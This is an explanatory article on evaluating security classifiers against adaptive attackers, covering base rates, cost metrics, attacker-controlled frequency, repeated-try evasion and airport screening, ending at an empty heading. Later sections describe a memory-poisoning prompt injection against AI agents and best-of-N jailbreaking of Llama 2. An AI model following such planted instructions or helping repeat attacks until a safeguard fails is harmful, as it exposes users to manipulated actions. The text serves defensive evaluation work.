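# Evaluating classifiers against active adversaries

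## What a classifier's score measures and what an attacker changes

A security classifier sorts incoming items into good and bad. It might separate spam from wanted email, malware from harmless software, fraudulent payments from honest ones, or prompt injections (instructions smuggled into text that an AI model will read) from ordinary content. Developers usually train the classifier on items that people have already labelled, then report how well it sorts other labelled items that were not used in training. But spammers and fraudsters lose money when a classifier stops them, so they change what they send, and the reported score may no longer apply. Someone who changes their items in response to the classifier is an active adversary, and an evaluation against active adversaries tries to measure how well the classifier performs when they make such changes.

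The subject grew out of spam filtering and intrusion detection (finding break-ins from the logs and traffic of computer networks) in the early 2000s. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how simple statistical filters did well against spam until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu) describes the same arms race, and *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives an early classification of possible attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) corrects the many later researchers who date the field from 2014, when attacks on image-recognition networks became famous; it began ten years earlier. *Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006) quotes a complaint about the older way of testing, credited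 to the website taint.org, that Reuters-21578 "never tried to evade your classifier". Reuters-21578 is a collection of news stories on which researchers routinely tested text classifiers.

### Counting the right and wrong answers

A classifier uses features, which are measured properties of an item. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) gives an example with only one feature. Malware has taken over some computers and uses them to send spam. A detector counts the emails each computer sends in a day and raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold. (Most classifiers combine many features into a single suspicion score, but they also compare that score with a threshold.) Suppose, with invented figures, that a network has 1,000 computers, 100 of which carry the malware, and that the threshold is 200 emails a day.

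| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells are the four outcomes: 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 18 false positives and 882 true negatives. Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector sorts correctly, here 972 out of 1,000 computers, or 97.2%. The detection rate is the share of bad items that it flags (90%), and the false positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags (2%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad, here 90 out of 108, or 83%. Accuracy and precision both depend on the base rate, the share of all items that are bad. Accuracy alone can therefore make a detector look better than it is. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate on this network.

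Lowering the threshold catches more infected computers and accuses more clean ones. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows this exchange by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Where on the curve to stand depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and let $p_g$ and $p_b$ be the shares of good and bad items. The expected misclassification cost per item is then

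$$C = c_{FP}\,p_g\,\mathrm{FPR} + c_{FN}\,p_b\,(1-\mathrm{DR}),$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and DR the detection rate. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the ten missed computers in the table weigh 50 against the 18 false alarms, and the defender (whoever builds, tunes and runs the classifier) has reason to try a lower threshold.

No threshold removes every mistake, because some clean computers send a lot of mail, such as newsletters, and some infected ones send very little. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, given how the features of good and bad items are distributed. It measures how much the two distributions overlap.

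### The assumption behind a test score

All these figures describe the items in the table. To read them as a forecast, one has to assume that future items will come from the same distribution as the test items. Write $x$ for an item's features, $h$ for the classifier, and $f_g$ and $f_b$ for the distributions of features among good and bad items. Accuracy is an average over those distributions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(h) = p_g \Pr_{x\sim f_g}[h(x)=\text{good}] + p_b \Pr_{x\sim f_b}[h(x)=\text{bad}].$$

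A test set is a sample from the mixture, so the share of correct answers on it estimates this average, and a bigger sample estimates it better. The classifier $h$ varies in the formula while $f_g$ and $f_b$ stay where they are. Once attackers react, this ceases to be true of $f_b$. They apply a transformation $T$, a rule for changing the features of bad items, and they choose it with the classifier in view, so that the formula becomes

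$$\mathrm{Acc}(h) = p_g \Pr_{x\sim f_g}[h(x)=\text{good}] + p_b \Pr_{x\sim f_b^{T(h)}}[h(x)=\text{bad}].$$

Now the distribution we average over also depends on $h$. A larger test set does not fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the average over the old distribution.

The same structure turns up wherever predictions influence what they predict. A traffic service that announces an empty road will soon have filled it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general case a formal treatment in which every model $\theta$ has its own distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the one that arises after its deployment, and they counted people who adjust their features to suit a classifier as a special case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the resulting error (or "risk") into two parts. Let $\phi$ be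 the model that was running when somebody collected the data. Then

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

This is a tautology, as they admit, but a useful one. An ordinary test set estimates the term before the brackets. The bracketed term is the effect of people's reaction to the new model, and existing data generally contain no information about it because nobody has reacted yet. The formalism doesn't specify how people react. In its basic form it also ignores time, because a given model always produces the same distribution, whether attackers have studied it for a day or a year. For security work, the evaluator has to supply a model of the attacker.

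Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the base rate, so the curve can stay the same when the base rate changes. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on this, particularly where a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought the warning overstated. They argue that an epidemic makes more people ill without changing what the illness looks like, so a diagnostic test keeps its curve, "barring a mutation of the organism". Active adversaries normally do change what their attacks look like, which is the equivalent of a mutation. Fawcett and Flach also concede a harder case in mobile-phone fraud, where several kinds of fraudster operate at once. If one kind grows faster than the others,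 the features of fraud as a whole change and the curve may move, even though no single fraudster has done anything new. Fraudsters who drop the methods that get them caught would produce the same kind of shift.

### The detector that counts emails

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use the email detector to show where such a contest may lead, and the invented network can illustrate this with numbers. Suppose most infected computers at first send about 1,000 emails a day. The attackers then learn about the detector and cut every infected computer to 190. The detector still flags the same 18 clean computers but no longer flags any infected ones. Although its code hasn't changed, its accuracy has dropped from 97.2% to 88.2%, below that of a detector that never raises an alarm.

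The defender responds by lowering the threshold to 150. This catches all 100 infected computers but raises 27 false alarms, and accuracy returns to 97.3%. The attacker then cuts to 140 emails, and accuracy at the same threshold falls to 87.3%. Both figures are correct for the same detector at the same setting. They differ by ten points because the first was measured after the defender's move and the second after the attacker's.

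Both sides face limits. The defender can lower the threshold only while the false alarms remain tolerable. Suppose the network's staff will tolerate at most 45 of them, 5% of the clean computers, and that a threshold of 120 emails a day produces that many. The malware's authors can escape any threshold by sending almost nothing, but then the malware earns almost nothing. So they settle at perhaps 115 emails a day, since sending more would set off the alarm and sending less would lose them money. Neither side then gains by moving again, so this is an equilibrium in the game-theory sense. Dalvi and colleagues describe the same limit for spammers, who will not change a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

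At this resting point the detector catches no infected computers and scores 85.5%, but it has prevented almost nine tenths of the spam, because each infected computer now sends 115 emails a day instead of 1,000. The table of counts doesn't record this benefit. If 115 emails a day don't cover the cost of running the malware, the attackers will give up and the defender will have won outright. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues advise defenders who find the resting point unsatisfactory to add features, such as the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system.

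An attacker can raise even the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, because it depends on the distributions of both good and bad items, and the attacker controls the distribution of bad ones. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated good and bad items with a single feature whose values followed two well-separated bell curves. Before the attacker changed the bad items, the best possible rule misclassified 0.22% of all items. Afterward, even the rule that was optimal against the transformed items let a significant proportion of them through.

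### Evasion, corrupted training data and ordinary drift

The malware authors in the example practise evasion by changing bad items so that a trained classifier passes them. They could also attack earlier, by inserting or altering some of the training examples. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) calls this data poisoning and distinguishes it from evasion, which happens after deployment. A malware author who controlled computers that the defender believed to be clean could have them send a little more mail each week, so that the next round of training set the threshold higher. NIST traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against systems that generate signatures for recognising computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

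Evasion and corrupted training data require different experiments. Under evasion, the deployed classifier is the one that was tested, but the items it classifies have changed. Corrupted training data produce a different classifier, so measuring the damage requires repeating the training with the attacker's examples included. In practice the two problems overlap, because the usual response to evasion is to retrain on recent items, some of which the attacker wrote. Retraining also doesn't stop evasion permanently. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes retraining as a cycle in which each new model shifts the data again and soon needs replacing.

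Data also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. For example, an office adopts a new mailing system, and its clean computers start to send more email. Engineers call this drift and have learning methods that adapt to it. Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods fall short against an adversary because they let the source of the data change over time, but not as "a function of the classifier itself". In principle, one can distinguish drift from an adversary's response by asking whether the change would have happened if the classifier had never gone into service.

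The distinction matters when a defender compares detectors on recent data. Last month's items provide a fair test if the data have merely drifted, but not if attackers have adapted to the detector in use at the time. Suppose that detector A is in use and B is a candidate to replace it. Attackers built the recent malware to evade A, without knowing about B. B will tend to look better for that reason alone, and may lose the advantage soon after it replaces A. Older data help a little. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest treating the earliest known bad items, such as spam from the mid-1990s, as a sample that attackers had not yet transformed.

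### What the attacker knows

How far attackers can adapt depends on what they know. Attackers with white-box access have full knowledge of the model's internals, while those with black-box access see only its outputs. NIST recognises a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as knowing which features the classifier uses but not its training data.

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher system not depend on secrecy and be able to fall into enemy hands without harm, so that all the security lies in the key. Cárdenas and Baras apply this principle to classifiers and, in their intrusion-detection example, assume an attacker who "knows everything that we know". This assumption is cautious. Designs leak, and a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should hold against an ignorant one with the same powers. Biggio and Roli therefore treat white-box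 tests as giving an upper bound on the damage, but they call the bound empirical, and it can be no better than the attack the testers constructed.

The objection is that few real attackers know so much. As early as 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked instead how an attacker might learn enough about a classifier to evade it. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind. But total ignorance is also unrealistic. Biggio and Roli observe that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker must have some idea of which features matter to the classifier, since otherwise the changes would have no effect. For example, adding code that never runs to malware won't fool a detector that monitors how programs behave when they run. Whoever wrote the spam malware needs to know only that somebody is counting emails to guess the rest.

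## Rare attacks and attackers who set their own frequency

One computer in ten carried the malware on the invented network above. Most threats that security classifiers look for are far rarer, and rarity can make a detector useless even when its detection rate and false positive rate look excellent. This problem exists before any attacker reacts to the detector, and attackers can make it worse because the frequency of their attacks is the easiest thing for them to change.

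### Why most alarms are false

Write $p$ for the base rate. Out of $N$ items, $pN$ are bad, and the detector flags a share DR of them. The other $(1-p)N$ items are good, and it flags a share FPR of those. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{p\,\mathrm{DR}}{p\,\mathrm{DR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Dividing true alarms by false ones makes it easier to see what matters:

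$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{DR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The detection rate cannot exceed 1, so when $p$ is small, precision can be high only if the false positive rate is also very small. For even half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate must be about as small as the base rate. The email detector, with its 90% detection rate and 2% false positive rate, had a precision of 83%. On a network where one computer in 10,000 is infected, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 0.45%, or one infected computer among every 223 it flags.

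People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones. A patient who tests positive therefore has just under a 1% chance of being ill.

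Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen users. Each day it writes a million log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% are. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% does much less harm. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it reduces precision from 67% to 58%.

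In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, 2000), Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Research on industrial plant operators suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Security specialists have also long known that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

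Precision and the false positive rate both depend on what counts as one item. In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) report that their own very simple detector seemed to have a better ROC curve than a more sophisticated one that other researchers had built. But they had counted every program that ran on the computers, while the other team had counted only runs of the four programs under attack. The simple detector raised more false alarms, but its false positive rate was lower because the denominator was much larger.

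### Metrics that include the base rate

An ROC curve hides all this. The expected misclassification cost does take the base rate into account, but in its simple form it assumes that the operator always does what the detector recommends. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, dropped that assumption. Let $k = c_{FN}/c_{FP}$ be the cost of a miss measured in false alarms. The expected cost per item, for an operator who always takes the cheaper course, is then

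$$C^* = \min\{k\,p\,(1-\mathrm{DR}),\ (1-p)(1-\mathrm{FPR})\} + \min\{k\,p\,\mathrm{DR},\ (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}\}.$$

The first minimum covers items that the detector passes. The operator can leave them alone and accept the losses from any missed attacks, or respond anyway and waste effort on the benign ones. The second minimum covers alarms, which the operator can ignore or act on.

Ulvila and Gaffney applied the formula to a detector modelled on one from the 1998 evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. They assumed that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. Under that assumption, the operator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million are intrusions, and treat every session as an intrusion if more than about 7 in 1,000 are. The detector is worth consulting only between those limits, and its best threshold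 changes several times as intrusions become more common. At the evaluation's base rate of 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, the best threshold caught 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 0.015%.

Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (2006), objected that nobody knows $k$. They also showed that if $k$ is very small or very large, the detector's two rates drop out of the formula altogether, leaving $kp$ or $1-p$. The second complaint seems weak, since at those extremes nothing the detector reports would change what a sensible operator does. The first is serious, and their answer to it was a metric that needs no costs. Let $X$ record whether an item is bad and $Y$ whether the detector flags it. The entropy of $X$ measures how uncertain we are about an item before we consult the detector:

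$$H(X) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the detector removes, where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know its output. The intrusion detection capability is the share removed:

$$C_{ID} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}.$$

A detector's capability is 0 if its alarms carry no information and 1 if it is never wrong. Gu and colleagues considered a detector with a 10% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate, at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Its capability is 0.14. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises this only to 0.18, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises it to 0.31. The metric therefore reflects Axelsson's point that false positives matter more when attacks are rare, but misses still affect it, whereas they barely affect precision.

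The detector with the higher capability may not be the one an operator would want. Gu and colleagues compared PAYL, which flags network packets with an unusual mix of byte values, with Snort, which looks for the signatures of known attacks. They tested both on about six hours of campus web traffic to which they had added attacks. PAYL caught 10.6% of the attack packets with a false positive rate of 0.07%. Snort caught only 1.2%, but its false positive rate was about a thousand times lower. PAYL's capability was 0.033 and Snort's 0.008, so they concluded that PAYL had performed better. But by the precision formula, only about one PAYL alarm in 650 was real, compared with about one in seven for Snort. An operator with an hour a day to check alarms might well prefer Snort. The comparison also put Snort at a disadvantage, because the attacks came from a tool that tried to evade Snort but not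 PAYL.

The metric also has costs built into it. Cárdenas and colleagues proved that maximising $C_{ID}$ is the same as minimising an expected cost in which each outcome costs $-\log \Pr[X\mid Y]$. For one detector from the 1998 evaluation, at its best setting, a miss costs 72 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio follows from the base rate and the detector's own error rates rather than from anyone's choice, and it changes when those rates do.

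The third proposal leaves the trade-off to the user. Cárdenas and Baras introduced the B-ROC curve (B for "Bayesian") in *B-ROC Curves for the Assessment of Classifiers over Imbalanced Data Sets* (2006). The vertical axis is still the detection rate, but the horizontal axis is now the share of alarms that are false:

$$B_{FA} = 1-\text{Precision} = \frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,\mathrm{DR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

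This depends on $p$, so a single ROC curve gives a family of B-ROC curves, one for each base rate the user thinks possible. The table shows two settings of a hypothetical detector at five base rates.

| Base rate | False share of alarms at DR 99%, FPR 1% | False share of alarms at DR 70%, FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 59% |
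| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 93% |

On an ordinary ROC plot, both settings would sit almost on the vertical axis, and the higher one would look better. But if attacks are as rare as 1 in 1,000, most operators would choose the lower one. The B-ROC curve shows this without requiring anyone to assign a cost to a missed attack. However, it only displays the possible base rates, and the user still has to guess which one will apply.

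### Letting the attacker choose the base rate

The guess is hard because attackers influence the answer. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that attackers can change every quantity in these formulas. They can lower the detection rate by disguising their attacks, or raise the false positive rate by sending harmless traffic designed to set off alarms. Changing the base rate takes less skill, since they only have to attack more or less often.

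Whether attackers do more damage by attacking more or less often depends on the metric. Expected cost is usually highest when they attack as often as they can, while precision is lowest when they attack as seldom as they can. In the imagined installation, with a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two intrusions a day produce two real alarms for each false one. One intrusion a month produces one real alarm among thirty false ones, and by then staff may have stopped reading the alarms.

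Cárdenas and Baras isolate the attacker's control of frequency in a small game. The attacker can choose any attack frequency $p$ from 0 to 1 but cannot alter the features of an attack, so the detection rate and false positive rate stay fixed. The detector is poor, with a false positive rate of 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.75. (In the version that Cárdenas and colleagues describe, it is a "watchdog", a device in a wireless network that listens to check whether its neighbours pass on messages as agreed.) Misses and false alarms count equally, so the operator wants to minimise the probability of error and the attacker wants to maximise it. The operator has four possible rules.

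| Rule | Probability of error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore everything | $p$ | 1, at $p=1$ |
| Follow the alarm | $0.5-0.25p$ | 0.5, at $p=0$ |
| Do the opposite of the alarm | $0.5+0.25p$ | 0.75, at $p=1$ |
| Investigate everything | $1-p$ | 1, at $p=0$ |

The second row, for example, is the sum of the false alarms, $0.5(1-p)$, and the misses, $0.25p$. An operator who has to commit to one rule should follow the alarm, because that rule has the lowest worst-case error rate. The attacker will then almost never attack, and the operator will be wrong about half the time.

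The operator can do better by choosing at random. Suppose that for each item the operator ignores the detector with probability $q$ and follows it otherwise. The probability of error is then

$$q\,p + (1-q)(0.5-0.25p) = 0.5(1-q) + p\,(1.25q-0.25).$$

The attacker controls only $p$, and $p$ has no effect if the last bracket is zero. That happens at $q = 1/5$, when the error is $0.5 \times 4/5 = 2/5$. The operator then acts on only four fifths of the alarms, which lowers the false positive rate from 0.5 to 0.4 and the detection rate from 0.75 to 0.6. The operator now misclassifies 40% of good items and 40% of bad ones, so the total error is 40% whatever mixture the attacker sends.

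No other strategy can guarantee less. To see this, let the attacker choose $p = 2/5$. Ignoring everything then gives an error of 0.4, and so does following the alarm ($0.5-0.1$). The other two rules each give 0.6. Any random mixture of the four gives an error between 0.4 and 0.6, so the operator cannot get below 2/5. Each strategy is a best reply to the other, and this makes the pair an equilibrium. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the probabilities that the operator gives to the four rules,

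$$r^* = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{p}\ \Pr[\text{error}] = \tfrac{2}{5}.$$

The order in this formula means that the operator commits to $\pi$ first, and the attacker sees it before picking $p$. If the operator had to use a single rule, moving second would help the attacker: the error would be 0.5, compared with 0.4 if the attacker committed first. Randomising removes that advantage, provided the attacker cannot see which items the operator is about to ignore.

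An operator might instead minimise the average error on past data. If 10% of past items were attacks, the best rule on that data is to ignore everything, which gives an error of 10%, while the random strategy would have been wrong 40% of the time. But once attackers notice that nobody investigates, they can attack constantly, and the error rises to 100%. The 10% figure was correct only for the past frequency of attacks, which attackers were free to change. The random strategy's error is 40% at any frequency.

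In this example, the guarantee adds 30 percentage points of error for as long as the attackers don't react. Cárdenas and Baras accept that such evaluations are pessimistic, since real attackers rarely set out to maximise a classifier's error. Spammers want their mail delivered and don't care how many honest messages the filter blocks. The bound still applies to them, because it holds for every attack frequency, whatever the attacker's reason for choosing it. It limits only the error rate, though. If the attacker goes from $p=2/5$ to $p=1$, the error stays at 40%, but missed attacks rise from 16% of all items to 40%. An operator who minds misses more than false alarms should include those costs in the game from the start, and look for the strategy at which good and bad items have the same expected cost. The bound fails if attackers can change their features, since the false-alarm and miss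 rates would no longer be fixed.

Cárdenas and colleagues tried a version of this worst-case reasoning on records from the 1998 evaluation. Their detector flagged a program whenever it ran with an unusually long input, a sign of one common kind of attack. They tuned it on two weeks of data with 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks, where the best threshold had an expected cost of 0.028 per run. On three other weeks, the same threshold had a cost of 0.069, even though attacks were rarer, which should have lowered the cost. They then retuned the detector, assuming that a tenth of the attacks would go undetected and that there would be some extra false alarms. The new threshold was about twice as high, with a worst-case cost of 0.052. Its actual cost on the other three weeks was 0.027.

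So the pessimistic choice met its guarantee and outperformed the optimistic one. However, the demonstration was small, with only 13 attacks in the tuning data, and nobody in the other three weeks was reacting to the detector. The change in those weeks was closer to ordinary drift, since some harmless programs ran with longer inputs than before. The result also depends on the allowances for extra misses and false alarms, which Cárdenas and colleagues admit are hard to estimate.

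### How often published evaluations go wrong

More than twenty years after Axelsson's warning, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) reviewed 30 papers that leading security conferences had published over the previous decade. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, they checked these papers for ten pitfalls: the base-rate fallacy, sampling bias, inaccurate labels, data snooping (letting the training process use information it would not have in practice), spurious correlations, biased choice of parameters, inappropriate baselines, unsuitable performance measures, testing only in the laboratory, and unsuitable assumptions about the attacker. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Unsuitable performance measures, laboratory-only tests and unsuitable assumptions about the attacker each affected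 more than half.

More recent studies of intrusion detection still report accuracy prominently. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found that careful studies disagree about which kind of algorithm is best. One reports 99.9% accuracy for random forests (collections of decision trees) and 98% for two kinds of neural network, while others rank various kinds of neural network first. Le attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in study design, which can change the scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms. The base rate is another reason not to trust the ranking. In the imagined installation, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate, so a score of 99.9% doesn't show that a detector is useful.

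The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose a filter checks everything an agent reads for prompt injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. If a task involves reading 200 items and the filter's mistakes are independent, it will interrupt 87% of the tasks in which nothing is wrong. Readers who learn that such a filter stops 99% of attacks can therefore tell little about whether it is usable, unless they also know its false positive rate and the number of checks per task.

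For some attacks on agents, it isn't clear what to count. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, including 18 on defences and 13 on benchmarks and evaluation. None of the benchmarks it covered tests attacks that unfold over several sessions. In one such attack, a web page plants false information in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent acts on it weeks later in an unrelated task. A defender could try to detect the page, the stored memory or the eventual action. Each has its own base rate, so a detector that scored well on one could produce far too many false alarms on another.

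## Attackers who choose what to send by trying the classifier first

In the game above, attackers could change only how often they attacked. Most can also choose what to send. Even without understanding the classifier, they can make several versions of an attack, test each one against it, and use only those that pass. The attacks they use are then no longer typical of the ones they make, even though the classifier and their skill at disguise haven't changed.

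### The odds after several tries

Suppose a spam filter catches a share $d$ of the versions that a spammer writes. If the filter's verdicts on $k$ versions are independent, it catches all of them with probability $d^k$, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$P = 1-d^k.$$

At a detection rate of 95%, one version has a 5% chance. With 20 versions the chance is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

| Detection rate per try | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
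|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The filter's log may show 19 of the 20 versions blocked, which looks like 95% detection. The spammer can then send a million copies of the twentieth, and the filter will catch none of them. In the notation used earlier, this kind of selection is a transformation $T$ that keeps only the part of the bad distribution that the classifier passes:

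$$f_b^{T(h)}(x) = \frac{f_b(x)}{1-d}\ \text{ if } h(x)=\text{good, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The formula also applies to people who try to get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and now old model. A second model, acting as judge, flagged no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but flagged at least one for half of the requests when they sent each 100 times. The judge's mistakes may explain some of this increase, because they accumulate too. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals as harmful answers has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 refusals, if its mistakes are independent.

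The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. On another model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack allowed up to 25 responses beat a one-response attack by 32 percentage points. When both attacks could have five responses, the first trailed by 50 points, although this change also cut its parallel searches from five to one.

### Similar versions, costly tries and missing feedback

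Verdicts on different versions are rarely independent. If the filter recognises the web address of the spammer's shop, and every version contains that address, twenty versions are hardly better than one. Let $\theta$ be the chance that one version of a particular attack passes, and let it vary from attack to attack. The average chance of success within $k$ tries is then

$$P = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^k\big].$$

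Suppose $\theta$, the chance that an attack passes the classifier on one try, averages 5% across attacks. If every attack has the same 5% chance, at least one of 20 tries succeeds 64% of the time. If one attack in 20 always passes and the others never do, 20 tries succeed only 5% of the time, the same as one try. Any variation in $\theta$ across attacks lowers the chance of success in 20 tries below 64%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for unknown probabilities. If most attacks are nearly hopeless and a few are nearly certain to pass (parameters 0.05 and 0.95), the chance of success in 20 tries is 17%. An evaluator who has tried each attack only once knows the average of $\theta$ but not its spread, so they cannot tell these cases apart.

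Each try also uses some of the attacker's resources. If each uses an amount $c$ and tries are independent, a success takes $c/(1-d)$ on average, which is 20 tries' worth at 95% detection and 100 at 99%. Attackers will keep trying if a success is worth more to them than that. Defenders can raise the amount by acting on failed attempts. If each blocked try carries a 10% risk that the defender shuts the attacker out for good, then at 95% detection even an attacker with unlimited patience succeeds with probability $0.05/(0.05+0.95\times0.1)$, or 34%.

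Attackers can choose what to send only if they find out which versions passed. A spammer with a mailbox on the target service can check which ones arrived. A spammer who never learns this has to send every version and loses 95% of them. If the decision is partly random, a version that passes once may not pass again, which gives random checks an advantage over predictable ones.

### The carnival booth at the airport

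In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that terrorists could test the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which US airports had used since 1999, before attacking. CAPS compared passengers' records with a secret profile, and staff gave extra scrutiny to those with the highest scores and to a few others picked at random. Passengers could tell when they had been chosen for extra scrutiny. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on ordinary flights without weapons, note who was chosen, and arm a member who had repeatedly been let through.

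In their example, staff have time to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search finds a weapon 75% of the time and a basic one 25% of the time (both figures are invented). If staff choose everyone at random, they catch an armed terrorist with probability $0.08\times0.75 + 0.92\times0.25$, or 29%. Now let the profile pick 6% of passengers and chance pick 2%, and let $c$ be the probability that the profile flags the terrorist. The probability of an arrest becomes

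$$0.75\,(0.02+c) + 0.25\,(0.98-c) = 0.26 + 0.5c.$$

This is higher than 29% only if $c$ is above 6%, the share of all passengers that the profile picks. For an ordinary terrorist, $c$ may well be above 6%, but for one whom CAPS has repeatedly passed, it may not be. As $c$ falls to zero, the chance of an arrest falls to 26%.

Nobody outside the government knew the real scores, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated profiles of varying accuracy. With every profile, CAPS did worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged flights before an attack. This comparison doesn't show that a more accurate profile still forces the group to test more members to find one who passes. In their most accurate profile, terrorists average 70 points and other passengers 20, both with a standard deviation of 20. I estimate from these normal distributions that this profile would flag about five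 terrorists in six, so a group would have to test about six members to find one who passes.

The argument therefore depends on the group having enough members. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, objected that real groups may be small, and that intelligence services may know who belongs together and flag them all. They also argued that a test flight can deter terrorists. For example, suppose a lone terrorist will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him, and he would succeed 15% of the time against a thorough search and 80% of the time against a basic one. If he doesn't test the system, his chance of success is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.8$, or 41%, so he attacks. If he tests it and is flagged, his chance is only 15%, so he gives up. He then attacks only in the 40% of cases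 where he isn't flagged, which lowers his overall chance of success to $0.4\times0.8$, or 32%.

This reply is right about the lone terrorist, but it no longer holds if he is joined by a second member whom the profile flags independently. The chance of finding an unflagged member is then $1-0.6^2$, or 64%, and the pair succeeds 51% of the time, so testing helps the attackers again. Martonosi and Barnett note that similar examples exist for groups, but those would need other figures or members whom the profile tends to flag together. The detection rate in their example is also badly misleading. Test flights reduce the share of the lone terrorist's attacks that staff stop from 59% to 20%, even though fewer attacks succeed, because the rate excludes the attacks he called off.

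Both pairs of researchers would rather improve the basic search, which attackers can't avoid by choosing who to send. In the random system above, raising the basic search's success rate from 25% to 40% increases the chance of an arrest from 29% to 43%.

### Finding the words a spam filter likes

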